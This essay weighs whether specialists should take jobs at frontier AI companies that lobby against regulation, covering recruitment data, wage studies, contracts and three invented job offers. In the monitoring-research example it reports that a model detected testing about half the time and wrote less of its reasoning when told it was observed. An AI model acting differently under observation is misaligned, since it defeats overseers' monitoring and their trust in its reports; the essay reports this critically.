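Facebook is the closest precedent from the technology industry. In March 2018, journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A year later, more than half a dozen former Facebook recruiters told Salvador Rodriguez of CNBC that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted the company's offers had fallen from about 85% in the 2017–18 academic year to between 35% and 55% by December 2018. Facebook said the numbers were wrong.

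Even if the recruiters were right, Facebook's workforce still grew by 36% in the year to March 2019. To make 100 hires, a company needs about 118 offers at an acceptance rate of 85% and about 222 at 45%. The lower rate means more work for recruiters, and perhaps slightly weaker recruits, but a company with enough applicants can still fill its posts. The recruiters' account also has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall the scandal caused.

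Economists have looked more carefully at whether disreputable work pays more. For *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), Robert Frank asked Cornell University students to choose between similar jobs at different employers. In one pair, the job was writing advertisements for either the American Cancer Society or Camel cigarettes. Students who preferred the charity wanted about $24,000 a year more, on average, to work for Camel, and half would have switched for $15,000 or less. The choice was hypothetical, and students with rent to pay might have accepted less.

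Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu compared actual wages in *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (2020). They matched Swedish workers with their employers and found that people earned about 9% less in environmentally sustainable sectors, with a larger gap among skilled workers. That fits the idea that polluters must pay extra, although the study can't rule out every other difference between the jobs as the cause.

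If a boycott raises wages by only that much, frontier AI companies will pay the premium with little difficulty. Nine per cent of OpenAI's average share grant is $135,000, and the company already pays far more than that to win a bidding war. In January 2026 even Cursor, which makes a coding application, was reported to have attracted an intern with a $20 million package (Renbarger and Weber, 2026, *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*). For a lobbyist on $300,000 a year, the extra cost would be $27,000.

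The companies also recruit from a wide pool. The Pragmatic Engineer lists Google and Meta as the two largest sources of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by companies such as Stripe, Microsoft and Amazon. Most engineers at those employers have probably never read the EA Forum, where much of the case for refusal appeared.

### Who remains when cautious people refuse

A boycott can change who works at a company without making the company smaller. Suppose 100 people are qualified for ten jobs, and 30 of them worry about AI. If half of the worried ones refuse to apply, the company can still fill every job from the remaining 85 candidates, but only 15 of them, or about 18%, are worried. If the company hires without regard to their views, it can expect fewer than two worried recruits instead of three.

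Economists have found this kind of sorting in a laboratory. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber measured how much people disliked acting immorally, then let them compete for different kinds of work. Immoral work paid more, and the people who minded it least were the most likely to do it. The economists warned that this sorting could be bad for society when the jobs allow people to cause harm.

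Refusals could weaken the pressure that an AI company's own employees put on it. Greg Brockman heard complaints about Leading the Future because OpenAI still employed people who cared about its politics. A boycott that kept such people out would make it easier for the next executive to donate. Refusing only lobbying jobs avoids most of this problem, since cautious engineers and safety researchers would stay. But the policy team might become less cautious, and it is small enough for one or two refusals to make a noticeable difference.

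Wealth may be changing who works at AI companies faster than any boycott is. Exame, citing Axios, reports that Amodei has worried that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Some researchers expect AI to automate part of their work soon and want to become financially secure first. People in that position have a strong reason to take the best offer and ask few questions about a company's lobbying.

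### Moving to a rival

Many people who leave one AI company join another. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If they had left to protest against Google's politics, they would mainly have strengthened other companies that lobby.

The same problem has occurred on a larger scale in the industry's history, as distrust of one developer has repeatedly led people to found another. All of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Alberto describes a chain in which people founded OpenAI to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. The public gained something from Anthropic's split with OpenAI, though less than it would have without the draft federal bill.

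Switching companies can still do some good if it rewards better conduct. Someone who turned down OpenAI while it supported the Illinois liability shield, and joined Anthropic because it opposed the bill, gave both companies a reason to behave better. Amodei's request to new recruits is meant to turn such choices into pressure. However, while candidates know which bills a company has endorsed and, often, where its executives' money went, they usually can't see the draft clauses it circulates in private. Competition for staff may therefore improve a company's public positions more than its private lobbying.

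Specialists sometimes leave the company with the better reputation, too. Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risks, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Someone might have good reasons for that move if they think safety work matters most at the less careful company. This is another difficulty with treating departures as votes on a company's ethics.

### The loss of public expertise

Some academics have turned the companies down because universities and governments need them too. Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas explain their choice in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), an essay for Lawfare. They have watched friends and colleagues leave prestigious universities, including their own, for the companies. They call the result a "Silicon Tower", in which fewer and fewer people hold the knowledge of advanced AI and the power that comes with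 it. As professors and students leave, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

Recent appointments suggest how much expertise is moving to AI companies. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese report on the competition for talent, names several scholars who joined Anthropic that year, including Chad Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth; Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia; and Jelani Nelson, who headed computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Jones joined while on leave, so he may return. These scholars aren't necessarily working to weaken regulation, and their research may benefit the public. But legislators who want advice on AI from someone with no stake in a frontier company now have fewer people to ask.

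This gives an academic a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on whether the job is harmful. It also changes the usual argument about replaceability. Anthropic could probably have found another good economist, but if it had hired one from a different university, the public would have lost that person's independence instead. More experts would remain outside the companies only if the companies hired fewer of them or there were more experts to hire.

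An engineer who refuses to join OpenAI is more likely to end up at another technology company than at a federal agency, because most of the jobs and money are there. The public benefits most directly when people already at universities or in government decide to stay. They give up a lot by staying, since few public employers can compete with share grants worth $1.5 million a year.

Experts who stay outside the companies also give up knowledge. Frazier and Chandar point out that people inside use models months ahead of anything the public can try. At OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day the median researcher works. A professor who stays away remains independent but may be judging older models. Outside experts therefore need access to unreleased models as well as a reason to stay outside, and for now the companies largely decide who gets that access.

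## How can a specialist judge a particular job?

The arguments for refusing and for joining both depend on facts that vary by job. An applicant can find out many of these facts before signing a contract by answering six questions.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| What will the role produce? | The job description, the team's recent work, the person who last held the post |
| Who will use it with legislators? | The manager, the policy team, company letters and testimony that cite the team's work |
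| What has the company said and filed on current bills? | Lobbying reports, legislative records, comments to agencies, policy posts, election filings |
| May staff publish or testify against the company's position? | The employment contract, the publication rules, current and former staff |
| How much of the pay depends on the share price? | The offer letter and the share plan |
| What event would make me leave? | The applicant's own answer, written down before joining |

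The first two matter most, because they show whether the job would protect the company from regulation. Applicants should ask what they would do in their first six months and get the duties in writing. 80,000 Hours has heard of cases where people applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk and companies encouraged them to try out for other roles instead. Current staff know the work best, but most believe in it. Former staff may be franker, though some left on bad terms and others can't speak freely.

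### Checking the public record

Federal lobbying reports list the subjects a company discussed and the offices it contacted. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) describes the reports for July to September. Anthropic listed AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

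A bill's appearance on such a list doesn't show whether the company supported it, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. The spending totals are even less informative. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter. That is slightly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported combined, but Meta also lobbies about social media and many other issues.

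State records are often better evidence of a company's position. Organisations in Illinois can file a slip for or against a bill before a committee hearing, and California's committee analyses list supporters and opponents. Applicants also need to know which version of a bill the company backed. Leading the Future, for example, endorsed New York's RAISE Act only after the governor, Kathy Hochul, had persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting duties and penalties.

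A company's public statements need to be checked against the legislation it drafts. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasts Anthropic's June 2026 statement on state authority with its draft bill. Someone applying to Anthropic that September could have read the statement but not the bill. Anyone interviewing for a policy job should ask to see the text the company is circulating, and offer to sign a confidentiality agreement if necessary. An applicant who takes the job after being refused would be agreeing to promote a text they haven't seen, though the refusal wouldn't prove that the text is bad.

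The Federal Election Commission's online database shows donations to super PACs, usually with the donor's name and employer. Applicants who search only for the company can miss donations from its executives, such as Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future, which were not in OpenAI's name. Non-profits such as Build American AI generally don't have to name their donors, so a company or its executives may have made donations that don't appear in the database.

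### Reading the contract

In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind drew attention to a clause in its British contracts that bars staff for life from criticising Google. Google has told staff it won't enforce the clause against people who leave, and has removed the lifelong restriction for new recruits. Existing contracts are unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

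British law makes such a clause void where it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. A former employee who wants to tell Parliament that Google is wrong about a bill has much less protection, because a political disagreement usually doesn't reveal a crime or danger. The clause may also silence people who could safely ignore it. One employee told the Washington Post that an unenforceable ban would serve "to basically intimidate people".

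Non-compete clauses, which stop staff from joining a rival for a time, can also make leaving expensive. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, said its staff wrote to him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and non-competes. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that Google called its terms standard. Nearly all non-competes are unenforceable in California, so the same employer's terms can be much harsher in London than in San Francisco.

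Applicants should also find out how much their pay depends on the share price. Suppose an offer includes a salary of $300,000 a year and $1.2 million in shares, granted in equal parts over four years, so that half of each year's pay is in shares. If a strict law reduced the company's value by 5%, the employee would lose $60,000 on the full grant. Shares are harder to sell before a company goes public, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). A recruit who plans to sell quickly may have to wait longer than expected.

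### A post drafting pre-emption language

The following three job offers are invented. In the first, a frontier developer offers a Senate aide a job in its Washington office. She would draft a clause that stops states from requiring safety audits, incident reports and published safety frameworks, and the company's lobbyists would take it directly to the people writing a federal AI bill.

A supporter of refusal would tell her to decline because the purpose of the job is to weaken state rules. Wiblin gives another reason to leave states some power. Exclusive federal control would put AI companies under the same people who control the military and the intelligence services, which he considers the most dangerous arrangement for anyone worried about concentrated power. Timing could matter too. thezvi accused Anthropic of trying to pass pre-emption while Republicans still controlled Congress, so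 a drafter hired in November could do more harm than one hired the following spring.

A supporter of working inside AI companies would advise her to accept if she could change the text. She knows how Senate offices read a bill and might persuade the company to narrow the clause. But if executives had already settled the wording and only wanted her contacts, this argument would not apply, and she should decline.

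The refusal supporter's advice should depend on what replaces the state rules. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act would also displace the main state laws on frontier AI, so a pre-emption clause alone doesn't show that a job is shielding work. He quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, who thinks a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time". If the company's bill imposed equally strong duties and let an agency tighten them, or let states keep stronger laws, the job might not be shielding work. A three-year limit on pre-emption, like the one in the Great American AI Act, would help less, because companies could release several generations of models in that time.

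She could test the company's intentions by asking whether it would still support the bill if Congress removed her clause. If the answer is no, pre-emption is probably its main goal.

### An alignment post whose results the company cites

The second offer is a job researching whether one AI system can monitor another and catch it misbehaving. In the team's last experiment, the monitor caught 95 of 100 planted attempts at misbehavior. The company then cited the result in a letter opposing a state bill that would require outside audits, arguing that its own monitoring was good enough.

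The letter's claim is too strong. If a model made 10,000 harmful attempts, a monitor with the same success rate would miss 500. Real attempts may also be harder to catch than planted ones, because a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

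Someone who wants people to refuse all work at frontier companies would tell the researcher to decline even if the letter didn't exist. In October 2026 Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, published an article headlined with similar advice from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI: "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Someone who opposes only shielding work could tell the researcher to accept, because the experiment's main effect is better monitoring and one line in a lobbying letter doesn't change that.

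A supporter of working inside AI companies would advise accepting the job, provided the researcher can publish the five misses as prominently as the 95 successes and correct the company when it overstates a result. Those rights would also reassure someone who refuses only some of this work. Both should advise declining if lobbyists choose the experiments or managers publish only the favourable results. The researcher can check for these problems by comparing the team's papers with the company's letters and asking former members what they could not publish.

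### A post writing and enforcing the safety policy

In the third offer, a company asks a former nuclear inspector to write its safety policy and decide whether each new model complies. 80,000 Hours often favours such work. A supporter of working inside AI companies would point out that the inspector might stop a dangerous release, which no outsider can currently do with much confidence.

A supporter of refusal would fear that the inspector might make the company look careful but couldn't stop anything. Astra gives some grounds for this fear. According to Rodriguez, testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. The inspector should ask who can overrule a decision, which release a predecessor last delayed, and whether the board or an outside evaluator hears about disagreements.

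If the chief executive could quietly waive the policy, the insider's case for taking the job would lose most of its strength. But if no one but the board could overrule the inspector, and the board had to tell an outside evaluator when it did, a critic who objects mainly to safety-washing would have good reason to support taking the job.

Whether a job counts as shielding work also depends on the law. Under California's SB 53, a well-written policy gives outsiders commitments they can hold the company to, while under Illinois's stalled SB 3444 it would also help protect the company from lawsuits. The inspector could write the same policy in both states and, if the Illinois bill passed, be doing shielding work only there. Anyone in this job should keep checking which liability bills the company supports.

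### Safeguards and their limits

Applicants can reduce some of the risks by writing down what would make them leave. A useful condition names an event that a friend outside the company could recognise in the news, such as "I'll go if the company asks Congress to cancel state incident-reporting requirements without an equal federal requirement." "I'll go if the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague to be much use. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner gives a similarly specific reason for resigning, writing that the restrictions in Google's Pentagon contract were even weaker than those in OpenAI's.

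Written conditions work poorly against gradual change. A company might weaken a bill in ten small edits, none of which meets the condition. The friend also can't remind the employee of the promise if the event is confidential. Reviewing the decision regularly, such as every six months, would partly address the first problem.

Another safeguard is to agree in advance which assignments the employee may refuse. The Senate aide could accept work on evaluators' access to information but decline to write pre-emption clauses. However, a colleague may write them instead, and most American employers can dismiss someone who becomes inconvenient. A union could make refusal safer, but the one DeepMind's British staff are trying to form would be the first at a frontier AI company (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

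A right to speak should cover publishing, testifying to legislators and talking to outside evaluators, and should specify who decides what is confidential. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October shows why. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, an evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

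Even if OpenAI's account is right, a researcher with general permission to discuss safety could lose the job over one technical detail. The company's security team had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal messages, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Applicants should ask what the company may inspect. A senior researcher may be able to negotiate these terms, while a junior one may only be able to find out what they are.

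Donating or limiting equity reduces the conflict of interest. In the earlier example, an employee who irrevocably gave away half the shares would personally lose $30,000 from the strict law instead of $60,000. But someone who plans to fund a favourite charity with the shares may still want the price to rise. An advocacy group that accepts them also gains from a higher price until it sells. Asking for more salary and fewer shares avoids this, although the employee's promotion and reputation would still depend on the company's success.

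### Where else to work

Government AI institutes are the closest alternative for the inspector. 80,000 Hours recommends the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which employ both researchers and policy specialists. It notes that the institutes struggle to match the companies' pay, so one more good candidate may be especially valuable there.

The researcher could join METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or a university group. 80,000 Hours lists groups at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, among others. Universities usually give researchers more freedom to publish, but they have less computing power and rarely have access to unreleased models.

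The Senate aide may have the best alternative of all, which is to stay in Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections for AI staff, mandatory incident reports and kill switches could win enough votes to override a veto. Someone has to turn those ideas into workable legislation, and either party could use an aide who knows how companies might exploit a loose definition. State legislatures need the same skills.

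Think tanks and advocacy groups also hire people to analyse and draft bills. LawAI and RAND do mainly research, while Encode campaigns for particular laws. Applicants should ask these employers about their funding too, since some, like Public First Action, take money from a frontier developer.

Independent evaluators need the same scrutiny, especially if new laws create a large market for audits. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. An engineer who turned down a frontier company to join such an auditor could take a lower salary and still end up certifying that company's models.
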